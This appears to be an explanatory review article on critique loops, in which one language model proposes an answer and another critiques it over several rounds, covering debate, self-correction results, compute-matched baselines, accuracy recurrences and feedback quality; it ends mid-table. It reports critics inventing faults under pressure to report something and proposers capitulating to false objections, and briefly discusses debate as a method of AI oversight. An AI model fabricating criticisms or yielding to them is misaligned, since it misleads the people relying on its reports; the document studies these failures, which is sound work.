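# Critique loops between language models: how a proposer and a critic revise a judgement over several rounds, and how the process fails

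## What a critique loop is and where the idea came from

A critique loop is a procedure in which one language model proposes an answer or a judgement, a second model reviews it, and the first model revises it in response. The second model may be a copy of the first under a different prompt. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that the number of papers on this and related uses of written feedback has grown from a handful in early 2020 to several hundred, in fields from programming and mathematics to clinical decisions and teaching. The idea is appealing because checking a piece of work is often easier than producing it. The evidence is mixed on whether language models check well enough for this to help.

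The model that answers and revises is the proposer (papers also say actor, generator or solver). The model that reviews is the critic (or reviewer, or verifier). A typical loop runs like this:

1. Propose. The proposer reads the task and writes an answer.
2. Critique. The critic reads the task and the answer, and returns a verdict (accept or reject) together with its reasons.
3. Revise. The proposer reads the critique and either changes the answer or defends it.
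4. Store. The surrounding program adds the answer, the critique and the response to a record that later rounds can draw on.
5. Test the stopping rule. If the critic has accepted, or the rounds have run out, the program ends the loop. Otherwise it goes back to step 2.

A round is one critique followed by one response, so a loop of n rounds takes 1 + 2n model calls.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the revision step as a formula:

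yₜ₊₁ = M(p, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here M is the model, p the instruction to revise, x the task, y₀ to yₜ the answers so far and f₀ to fₜ the critiques of them. The model's weights stay fixed and only the input changes between rounds, so any improvement must come from the text inside the brackets or from the extra computation of another call. Their version checks the stopping rule before revising, which saves a call when the critic has no complaint, and it allows at most four iterations.

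### One post, two rounds

Suppose a platform asks a model to label posts as harassment or not. A user writes: "Nobody wants you here, log off for good. He has sent me that three times this week. How do I report him?" The proposer labels the post harassment.

In the first round, the critic rejects the label and cites the second sentence, which shows that the author of the post is quoting an insult someone else sent them. It adds that the label should be "not harassment". This feedback is specific because it points to an identifiable part of the proposal's reasoning or material and explains what is wrong. It is also actionable because it names a change the proposer can make. "Consider the context more carefully" would be neither specific nor actionable. The proposer changes the label to the correct one, so the round counts as a rescue, which means that a wrong answer was corrected.

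A critic can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason. If the critic had rejected the label because the post was too short to be harassment, the verdict would have been correct, but the proposer would have learned nothing about quotations from the reason.

The program now stores the trajectory, which is the record of the attempt's steps, result and critique. It might also store a reflection, which is a short lesson for later posts, such as "check who is speaking before labelling an insult".

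In the second round the critic rejects the label again, objecting that the post names the man and exposes him to abuse. The post names nobody, so this is a false objection, one that alleges a fault the proposal does not have. If the proposer went back to "harassment" merely because the critic disagreed, that would be capitulation, and the round would count as damage because it turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the proposer instead replies that no name appears and keeps its label, the loop ends in deadlock, because it allowed two rounds and required the critic's acceptance. The designers then need another rule, such as keeping the last label or sending the post to a human moderator. An oppositional critic, one instructed or rewarded to disagree whatever the merits, would bring every post to this point, including those the proposer labelled correctly at the start.

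### Four arrangements with one vocabulary

Papers use "critique", "reflection" and "debate" for arrangements that differ in who may change the answer and who has the last word.

| Arrangement | Source of the criticism | Who may change the answer | What settles the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-criticism | The proposer, under a second prompt | The proposer | The proposer's last answer |
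| Separate critic | Another model, or a fresh session of the same one | The proposer | The proposer's last answer, on acceptance or at the round limit |
| Peers | Every model reads the others' answers | Every model | Usually a majority vote |
| Debaters before a judge | Each debater attacks the other's case | Nobody; each side defends its answer | The judge's decision |

A judge is a third party, either a model or a human, that reads the exchange and then decides, without revising anything. The harassment example belongs in the second row. The word "debate" causes the most confusion because it covers both of the last two rows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge, which is a method of oversight, from round-robin discussion with a vote, which is a method for raising accuracy.

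Any of the four in the table can also use information from outside tools, such as a program's test results or a search engine's output. Tayal and colleagues treat criticism grounded in tools as a separate category because it avoids the circularity of a model reviewing work with the same blind spots that produced it.

### A short history, 2018 to 2023

The oldest of these ideas is judged debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise the training of AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check. In this game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than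 to refute a lie", which Irving and his coauthors treated as an empirical claim that could be false in a given setting.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob wins if he can answer that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali beat her first answer. In the paper's only experiment, which was small, a classifier of handwritten digits that saw six pixels of each image went from 59.4% to 88.9% accuracy when two competing agents chose the pixels. More recently, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) set out what an argument for the safety of an AI research agent would need if developers trained the agent through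 debate, and listed the research problems still open.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) moved from games to written criticism in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The paper also separated tasks that later loops tend to combine: detecting whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, judging whether the description is valid, and rewriting the answer with or without a critique. They found no clear evidence that the gap between models' ability to detect flaws and their ability to describe them shrank as models got larger.

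In two papers from March 2023, the critique went back to a model instead of a person. In *Self-Refine*, a single model wrote, criticised and rewrote, and its scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks such as dialogue and code optimisation. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems amounted to "everything looks good". *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between an actor, an evaluator that scores each attempt and a model that writes reflections for the next attempt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt.

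In May 2023, Du, Li and colleagues tested a loop between peers in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Three copies of ChatGPT answered separately, read one another's answers and updated their own over two rounds. Accuracy rose from 67.0% for one copy to 81.8% on arithmetic, and from 77% to 85% on grade-school word problems. The researchers remarked in passing that the models were rather "agreeable". The same month, Liang and colleagues combined two of the arrangements in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. Two debaters argue opposite sides, and a judge model either ends the debate or extracts an answer when time runs out. Liang and colleagues objected to self-criticism on the grounds that a model that has settled on an answer stops producing new ideas about it. One of their puzzles was how many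 times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle three times its size. A model reflecting on its own answer stayed with the intuitive one, 3, while the opposed debaters reached the correct one, 4.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of the reported gains depended on the answer key. In Reflexion's question-answering experiments, for example, the program compared each attempt with the correct answer and stopped once they matched, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7% after two rounds. They called this second setting, in which the model has only its own abilities to rely on, intrinsic self-correction. In the same setting, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense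 questions, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on the maths.

They found a second problem in the prompts. One Self-Refine task asked for text containing a list of 20 to 30 concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear. The feedback stage added that requirement. When the first prompt stated it clearly, the model included 81.8% of the concepts in one attempt, compared with 67.0% after self-correction with the original prompt. Adding self-correction to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%.

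*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on newer models and found gains on every benchmark when it pooled the models, though the gains were very uneven. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to revisit its solutions to logic formulas, which can be checked by substituting the values, its score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, its score went from 35.0% to 34.5%. The 2023 result is best read as a fact about the models of that year. The diagnosis behind it still seems to hold, which is that a model gains from revising when it can tell whether its answer is right.

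### Which claims carry over

Huang's negative result concerns self-criticism and may not apply to a separate critic. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ 32B flagged its own flawed reasoning in 17.3% of trials and another model's in 44.1%. This is one model on one kind of puzzle, and the comparison is biased because a model tends to make errors where it finds the reasoning hard. Still, the gap is large enough that a failure of self-criticism is weak evidence of what a separate critic would catch.

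However, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, lists four meanings of "separate": the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work, has no memory of earlier reviews, is not in a subordinate role, or is a different model. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. On a score combining errors found with false alarms avoided, the same model got 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, which is not a significant difference. One fresh-session review paired with one from a different model, GPT-5.4, caught 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh-session reviews caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The test is small, and Song could not verify all the records behind the same-model figures, so the study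 is better evidence for the distinctions between kinds of separation than for the size of their effects.

Results from debate between peers are harder to apply to critique loops, because no peer has the job of finding faults and the peers produce several answers before any criticism begins. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the effect of having several answers from the effect of exchanging them, and attributes most of the gain to the first. Success among peers is therefore weak evidence that criticism works. A proposer may still show the agreeableness that Du and colleagues noticed in peers, since it also reads messages that contradict its answer.

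Judged debate and critique loops create different incentives. A debater loses by changing its answer, whereas the purpose of a loop is to get the proposer to change a wrong one. Evidence that a judge decides better after hearing both sides therefore doesn't show that a proposer would revise well, and a proposer that revises badly might still leave a judge better informed. Both methods rely on critiques, which must be true and checkable to help either the judge or the proposer.

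### The equal-budget baseline

Differences in compute matter for every row of the table. A critique loop makes several model calls where a single answer takes one, so comparing the two mixes the effect of criticism with the effect of more compute. A fair comparison lets one model use as much compute as the loop, without any exchange between a proposer and a critic.

The usual way to use the same number of model calls is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question independently and takes the most common one. This works when correct answers agree and errors are spread across different answers. It is a strong method, and *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) cites a gain of 17.9 points on grade-school maths from the original self-consistency paper. The two-round loop about the harassment post made five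 calls, so it should be compared with a vote over five independent labels.

When Huang and colleagues applied this standard to peer debate, it lost its advantage and did worse than a plain vote. They reran the method of Du and colleagues on all 1,319 questions of the maths test, where the original had used 100. Three copies debating for two rounds, which produces nine answers, scored 83.0%, while a plain vote over nine answers scored 88.2%. Du and colleagues had also compared debate with a vote, but over only three answers.

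Counting answers still flatters the exchange, because each later call also has to read what the others wrote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent samples cost as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of models, T is the number of answers each one gives, and r is the share of a sample's tokens that belongs to the answer rather than the prompt. With three models, three answers each and r at 0.8, k is 18.6, so a debate that produces nine answers uses as many tokens as nearly nineteen samples.

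Newer and broader tests gave similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 small open models, comparing debates in which three models gave three answers each with votes over nine samples. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, a single model averaged 69.9%, debate 76.5% and the vote 76.8%; on common-sense questions the figures were 72.6%, 78.3% and 80.6%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-read the tables of nine published studies and found 123 comparisons where a multi-model system beat a single answer and a sampled baseline was also available. In 53 of them, the system did not beat that baseline. Most of the nine studies set out to test debate sceptically, so the proportion does not represent the whole field.

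A token budget can also go to a single model that reasons for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) held the number of reasoning tokens equal on questions that require chaining several facts. The single model matched or beat the multi-model designs, including debate, except when the budget was too small for useful reasoning. They explain this with a theorem from information theory. If a message M depends only on a context C, it cannot carry more information about the correct answer Y than C does (I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)). A critic that reads only what the proposer read can reason about the material again, but it cannot bring in a new fact. The theorem assumes a reader that makes perfect use of its context, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-model designs to catch up when the context is too long or noisy for a single model to use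 well. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that multi-model designs could also help when the models hold different evidence, when an outside check such as a test run filters the revisions, or when the models make different errors.

Debate sometimes beats voting over repeated samples. *MADIAVE* (2025) compared two copies of GPT-4o debating product attributes over five rounds with a vote over ten independent samples. Debate scored 87.91%, voting 86.69%, and a single answer 85.68%. Debate and voting used the same number of calls but not of tokens, so part of debate's lead may come from extra tokens. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of predictions from clinical notes, voting used about ten times the tokens of a single answer and barely improved on it, while several structured multi-model methods did better with similar token use. Samples from one prompt can share the same mistake, which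 voting then doesn't correct.

Voting also requires answers that can match, so it works for labels and numbers but not for essays. For free-form text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing the critique loop with a different method that uses the same number of tokens. In that method, the model writes several independent drafts, then reads them all in one final call and chooses one or combines them.

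## How accuracy changes from round to round

Whether a round is worth running depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines two probabilities to measure this. The confidence level (CL) is the chance that a right answer stays right after the round, and the critique score (CS) is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. These names can mislead when the loop has a separate critic, because both measure changes in the answer, which also depend on the proposer. If the proposer ignores every critique, CS is zero however good the critiques are.

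### The recurrence

Let A be the share of answers that are right. In the next round a fraction CL of the right answers stay right and a fraction CS of the wrong ones become right, so the new accuracy is

Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ × CL + (1 − Aₜ₋₁) × CS

For a single round, this is true by definition. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to forecast accuracy over several rounds by assuming that CL and CS stay the same in every round.

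To see where the forecast leads, look for an accuracy A* that a round leaves unchanged. Putting A* on both sides and solving gives

A* = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

At this point the round damages exactly as many answers as it rescues. Subtracting A* from both sides of the recurrence then shows how fast accuracy gets there:

Aₜ − A* = (CL − CS) × (Aₜ₋₁ − A*)

Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by CL − CS. After t rounds, starting from A₀, accuracy is

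Aₜ = A* − (CL − CS)ᵗ × (A* − A₀)

A model that starts a round with a right answer is normally more likely to end it with a right answer than a model that starts with a wrong one. CL is therefore larger than CS, and the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so the distance shrinks towards zero over successive rounds.

The starting accuracy appears only in the part that shrinks, so it doesn't affect the limit. A proposer that starts with high accuracy has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to correct, while the reverse is true of one that starts low, so both move toward the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this on Llama3-8B by setting the first answers so that 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them were right. Accuracy ended up at the same value each time.

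### Two loops that start at 70%

If the proposer correctly labels 700 of 1,000 posts like the one in the harassment example, 300 labels are wrong before the critique begins. In the first loop, CL is 0.95 and CS is 0.30, so the first round makes 5% of the 700 right labels wrong (35) and corrects 30% of the 300 wrong ones (90). In the second loop, CL is 0.85 and CS is 0.20, so the first round makes 105 right labels wrong and corrects 60 wrong ones.

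| | CL 0.95, CS 0.30 | CL 0.85, CS 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| After round 1 | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| After round 2 | 79.1% | 62.6% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 57.1% |

CL − CS is 0.65 in both loops, so accuracy approaches its limit at the same rate in each, rising in the first and falling in the second. The second loop lowers accuracy here because the proposer starts at 70%, which is above the loop's limit. A proposer that started at 50% would gain from the same loop, reaching 52.5% after one round.

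So a loop that helped a weak model can hurt a strong one even if both rates stay the same. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes this point using different names for the rates (its harm rate is 1 − CL and its recovery rate is CS). At 95% accuracy, for example, a harm rate of only 2% removes 1.9 points of accuracy, so the loop has to correct 38% of the wrong answers to break even.

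### Rates measured on real models

The 2024 paper measured CL and CS for eleven models that were just asked the same question again. Four of its grade-school maths results are below, in percent, with the formula's limit for each.

| Model | Before | After one round | CL | CS | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 98.7 |
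| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2 | 60.9 | 95.9 | 5.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 88.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo corrected about three times as large a share of its wrong answers as Qwen2.5-72B did. Its accuracy still fell, because it changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 0.1% for Qwen.

When Yang and colleagues changed Llama3-8B's prompt in 2024, CS and CL mostly moved in opposite directions. A prompt that told the model to look for errors raised CS on the maths questions from 44.9% to 47.9%, but cut CL from 91.7% to 77.7%. By the formula, this lowers the limit from 84.4% to 68.2%, which is below the model's starting accuracy. A prompt that encouraged confidence had the reverse effect, raising CL slightly and reducing CS to 32.9%.

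Their 2025 paper has a similar case, in which the prompt "Are you sure?" sent Llama3-8B's maths accuracy down towards a limit below its start. At the other extreme, a perfect verifier that protects every right answer makes CL equal to 1, and the formula becomes

Aₜ = 1 − (1 − CS)ᵗ × (1 − A₀)

If revision never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, accuracy climbs towards 100% for any CS (the chance that a round corrects a wrong answer) above zero. With CS at 0.30 and a starting accuracy of 70%, accuracy would reach 79.0% after one round and 85.3% after two. The experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised protected correct answers in this way, by using an answer key to stop revision once an answer was correct.

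### What the forecast assumes

Yang and colleagues tested the forecast on eight models and eight datasets, though not on every pairing. They estimated CL and CS from one round, and the resulting predicted curve closely matched the results of five actual rounds. But the test covered a narrow kind of loop, with no critic. They asked the model the question again each round, showing it only its latest answer, and left external feedback to later work. Most critique loops also give the proposer the critique and often its earlier attempts, and failed attempts in the context can change what it does next.

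The assumption of constant rates is the one most likely to fail, and Yang and colleagues checked it directly only for Llama3-8B. Questions differ in difficulty, and the rescues come first from the easy ones. Suppose that, of the 300 wrong labels in the first example, half have a 60% chance of rescue in each round and the other half have none. Round one rescues 90 labels, so CS is 30%. That leaves 210 wrong labels, only 60 of which can still change. Round two rescues 36 of those 60, so CS falls to 17% although neither the proposer nor the critic has got worse.

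One way around this is to give each question its own rates of rescue (a wrong answer becoming right) and damage (a right answer becoming wrong). *MarkovScale* (2026) does so with a two-state model, in which an answer moves between right and wrong with fixed probabilities, and describes this as a deliberate simplification. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same model to argue for very long loops on hard problems. If rescue is more likely than damage on a given problem, the answer eventually has a better than even chance of being right, even when both events are rare. However, this can take many rounds. With a 5% chance of rescue and a 1% chance of damage in each round, the chance of a right answer approaches 83%, but takes about eleven rounds to get halfway there from its starting value.

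*Correction and Corruption* (2026) extends the two rates from self-revision to other steps in a multi-model procedure, and studies how they vary with the type of step and its input. This matters for critique loops because the proposer's input in a later round may be quite different from its input in the first.

The forecast can be tested against round-by-round scores. If the rates are constant, each change in accuracy is CL − CS times the previous one, so the first example gains 5.5 points, then 3.6, then 2.3. Accuracy can't rise and then fall, and the second gain can't exceed the first. If a real loop does either by more than chance would explain, at least one rate has changed between rounds.

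### Up to four rounds with a critic

In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen (2026) tested loops limited to between one and four rounds. The critic, usually a stronger model or the same model with more reasoning effort, marks each step of the proposer's solution as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and writes instructions for fixing the faulty ones. The proposer then rewrites the solution, keeping the steps marked correct. If the critic finds no errors, the loop stops early. The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), the 2025 AIME (30 competition maths problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

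Accuracy fell at least once as the limit rose in 9 of the 11 configurations in Chen's count. It never fell in a twelfth configuration that the count leaves out, GPT-5.4 Mini on programming, which went from 38.5% to 47.3%, 47.5% and 50.0%.

| Proposer, critic and test | One round | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, itself at high effort, AIME | 63.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
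| GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B, AIME | 53.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, GLM-5.1, AIME | 63.3% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4, itself at high effort, GPQA | 87.9% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B, GPQA | 68.2% | 71.7% | 73.2% | 67.7% |

This is weaker evidence against constant rates than it first appears, because each figure comes from a single run. The dip from 94.4% to 93.9% is one question out of 198, and three of the nine configurations that lost accuracy lost only one question. The fall from 73.2% to 67.7% is harder to dismiss because it amounts to eleven questions.

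In the same results, later rounds also helped. Six of the eleven configurations scored best at four rounds, three at three rounds and two at two rounds. None scored best at one round, so a designer who stopped there on the basis of the "2 of 11" figure alone would have chosen wrongly in every configuration. Chen argues from this variation that stopping rules should adapt to the case.

Comparisons with the unaided proposer are less reliable. In eight of the eleven configurations, accuracy after one round was below the proposer's unaided score, and one proposer's score on programming fell from 78.9% to 11.0%. A drop that large suggests the two scores came from different test conditions. GPT-5.4 Nano's unaided score of 26.7% on AIME also looks too low, because a vote over five of its answers scored 88.9%, far more than would be expected from five attempts at 26.7% accuracy. The differences between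 round limits are therefore more informative than the headline gain of 63 points.

Chen offers three explanations for the losses. In over-correction, the critic objects to a correct step and the proposer changes it. Errors can also compound, because the proposer rewrites the solution each round and may introduce a new mistake each time. In what Chen calls critique drift, the feedback becomes uninformative once the solution is nearly right. All three are plausible, and over-correction would directly lower CL, but the study doesn't measure how much each contributes.

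### One useful round, then almost nothing

In a larger test, accuracy changed much less from round to round. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop to detect sarcasm in posts that combine an image and a caption, a task close to the moderation example. The proposer drafts an analysis with a label, the critic comments on its reasoning, and the proposer rewrites the analysis from scratch. Both start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Training rewards the critic when its feedback turns a wrong label right and penalizes it when the proposer changes a right label to a wrong one, so it targets CS and CL directly.

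Nearly all the gain in F1 came in the first round, which raised it from 81.1 to 83.1 on a test set of 2,409 posts. F1 combines precision, the share of posts labelled sarcastic that are sarcastic, with recall, the share of sarcastic posts that the system finds. Over the next four rounds, F1 was 83.1, 82.8, 83.1 and 83.3.

Constant rates could produce such an abrupt levelling-off only if CL and CS were almost equal, which would mean that a wrong draft was about as likely as a right one to end up right. More likely, the first round corrected most of the labels that this critic could help correct, and later rounds went over the same hard cases again. The critic did matter, since F1 fell to 75.9 when the proposer revised without one. But even a single round did not always improve the results. On posts from Reddit, a source outside the training data, F1 fell from 84.8 to 83.7 because revision identified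 more of the sarcasm but also mislabelled more sincere posts as sarcastic.

Gains also shrink in later rounds when there is no separate critic. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) asked models to work out a compression program's output by reasoning alone, and to recover the input from the output in the same way. Self-reflection stopped helping after one revision. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy rarely rises after the first one or two rounds. It also finds that free-form answers drift in meaning in later rounds, while wrong multiple-choice answers tend to stay the same.

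### When the critic reviews again

The studies described so far follow the proposer's answer, whereas Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, looked at how a second round changes the criticism. Song reused the pieces with planted errors from the earlier study of separate reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece either once or twice, with the second review done under one of three conditions. In the first condition, the model also had the questions from its first review. In the second, it had both those questions and the author's answers, which another session of the model supplied. In the third, it started fresh, and Song pooled the findings of both reviews.

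| Condition | Planted errors found per piece | False alarms per piece | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Fresh second review, pooled | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

In every case, a second review found a few more real errors and raised many more false alarms. With questions and answers, it added about nine false alarms for each new error. Song attributes this mainly to pressure to report something, since the prompt asks for new errors after the first review has found the easy ones, and the model makes them up.

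A second problem was what Song calls review target drift. In a pilot, the reviewer began to criticise the author's answers instead of the work. In one case, three of the four new findings were about the answers. The pilot prompt had encouraged this by including an instruction to check them, but a revised prompt with an instruction to stick to the work reduced false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. Drift can't be the main cause of the poor scores, because the fresh reviewer saw no conversation and did worst.

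The result applies to critique loops with the important reservation that nobody revised the work between the two reviews. There were therefore fewer undiscovered errors left to find in the second review, and no new text to check. In a real loop, the proposer would have fixed some errors and perhaps introduced others. The critic would probably still raise false alarms, and each one could lead the proposer to make the work worse. The discussion of false objections covers how accurate a critic must be to avoid this. Testing a single model on planted errors also limits how far the exact ratios generalise.

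Song's data suggest that extra calls are better used for independent reviews than for a second round. When three reviews ran independently and a finding counted only if two of them agreed, F1 was 0.393, slightly above the single review and well above any second round. A second review may still be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than checking a false alarm, because recall rose in every condition.

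### Information gained per pass

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked whether revision brings a model closer to the right answer or just produces another sample. People and five language models answered a set of questions, then saw an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, and could keep or change it. For a question with a fixed set of answers, the researchers ran each model ten times and estimated p, the chance that it gives the right one. The information gained in pass k is

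ΔI = log₂(pₖ / pₖ₋₁)

For instance, going from 40% to 80% accuracy is a gain of one bit. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this measure rescales accuracy and adds no separate evidence. It is useful for putting different tasks on one scale.

On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, four of the five models did not do significantly better or worse by revising their own answers than by answering afresh, and the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly worse. When the models revised their ratings of film reviews on a scale from 1 to 10, all five did clearly worse. People improved on both tasks, going from 83.0% to 88.0% on the mathematics. The prompt explains part of the gap, because it asked whether the reader agreed or disagreed with the earlier answer. A version that asked for a change only if there was a specific error made the models revise less and reduced, but didn't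 eliminate, the harm on film ratings.

The researchers then ran up to five passes on the mathematics questions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The gain per pass fell to about zero after the first pass, whether a model revised its own answer, compared two of its own answers or read the other model's answer. A gain appeared only when the other model was the stronger one. That model supplied an answer rather than a critique, so a second round with a real critic might still help.

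In a further test, closer to a critique loop, the program told each model after the first pass whether its answer was correct, without giving reasons. The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers, so CL was close to 1. Models told that they were wrong often failed to find the right answer, so CS was much lower. Llama-3.1-405B fixed 16.8% of its wrong answers and Mistral-Large 17.1%, although a model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would fix 33.3%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 41.3%.

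### Where later rounds helped

If revision stalls because the model has nothing new to work with, outside feedback should delay the stall. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) gives some support for this. A trained model revises instructions for software agents based on what happens when the agents follow them. Over three revisions, the average score on tool-use tasks rose from 67.3% to 70.7% and then 76.6%, before falling to 75.3%. The second revision added more than the first, which is inconsistent with constant rates. But the percentages imply only about 150 tasks, so the three changes amount to about five more successes, nine more, and two fewer.

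Training the critic can also help a second revision. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), a small model with a trained critic rose from 62.4% on 500 maths problems to 70.2% after one revision and 71.6% after two, then fell to 71.0% and 70.8% after the third and fourth. The first revision added a net 39 correct answers and the second added seven. An untrained loop from the same start ranged between 62.2% and 65.6%. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) likewise finds that later revisions continue to correct wrong answers while spoiling a limited number of right ones. It uses a vote over several refined solutions to offset some of these losses.

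Tasks with no single right answer may leave more room to improve. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), plans for a simulated agent scored 12.4 without a critic, 14.6 after two rounds and 17.1 after four, but the reported spread was up to 7 points either way. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 write equations for how materials deform. The average fit improved in every round on skin, the hardest of three datasets, but results on the two rubber datasets varied too much between runs to show a trend.

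## What makes feedback specific and actionable

Designers usually tell the critic to be "specific and actionable", like the first critique of the harassment post. A critique can be both and still be useless, because the fault may be imaginary or the repair too hard. A useful critique therefore needs two more properties:

- Correct: the fault is real and the change would repair it.
- Within reach: this particular proposer has the ability and the information to make the repair.

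### One vague critique, rewritten four times

In the earlier harassment example, the proposer labelled the post harassment because of an insult in its first sentence, but the post's author is quoting that insult. The critic replies, "The reasoning is weak." This is true, but it doesn't specify which step is wrong or how to fix it. Each rewrite of the comment below lacks the property in the first column but has the other three.

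| Missing property | Critique |
| --- | --- |
| Actionable | "The first sentence is a quotation. The author received that insult and did not write it." |
| Specific | "Change the label to 'not harassment'." |
| Correct | "The last sentence names the man and exposes him to abuse. Add that as a second ground for the label." |
| Within reach | "The reasoning treats the first sentence as the author's own words. Open the man's account, find the three messages and cite them." |

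A capable proposer can work out the right label from the first rewrite, but a weaker one may not. The bare instruction to change the label would correct this post's label, but the proposer can't check it, and a proposer that obeys it would probably obey a wrong instruction too. The critique about naming the man is the most dangerous because an invented fault can be as detailed as a real one. The proposer sees only the post, so it can ignore the request about the three messages or make them up.

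A critique can give the right verdict on an attempt but bad advice on fixing it, or the reverse. In *CriticGEC*, Chang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a critic for Chinese grammar corrections and had two graduate students check 200 of the critiques intended for its training. The students found the verdict on the attempted correction right in 99.5% of them and the advice sound in 95.0%.

Published definitions of specific and actionable feedback differ. Madaan and colleagues called feedback actionable if it contained an action "that would likely improve the output", so their definition includes correctness. In *RbtAct* (2026), which concerns peer review, the prompt for judging actionability covers what to change, where, how, and how to tell that the change is done. It also requires the advice to be feasible, so a single score covers three of the four properties. *Generalizing Sports Feedback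 Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books* (2026) scores two of them separately. Specificity is scored from 1 to 4 for how precisely the feedback describes a climber's present movement, and actionability from 1 to 3 for how well it guides the next movement.

Human reviewers often name a problem without saying how to fix it. *ActReview* (2026) addresses this by rewriting their comments in two parts. The first states the deficiency, and the second explains what to revise, where, how, and what the revision should achieve. Since the original comment often lacks the second part, the method infers it from the authors' rebuttal.

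### Where the requirement came from

The evidence usually cited for specific, actionable feedback is a comparison in *Self-Refine*. Madaan and colleagues ran their loop with its normal feedback, with generic feedback, and with no feedback, where the model still revised its output. For slow code, the normal feedback might be "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop" and the generic feedback "Improve the efficiency of the code".

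| Task | Specific and actionable | Generic | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code optimisation | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Acronym generation | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
| Sentiment reversal | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |

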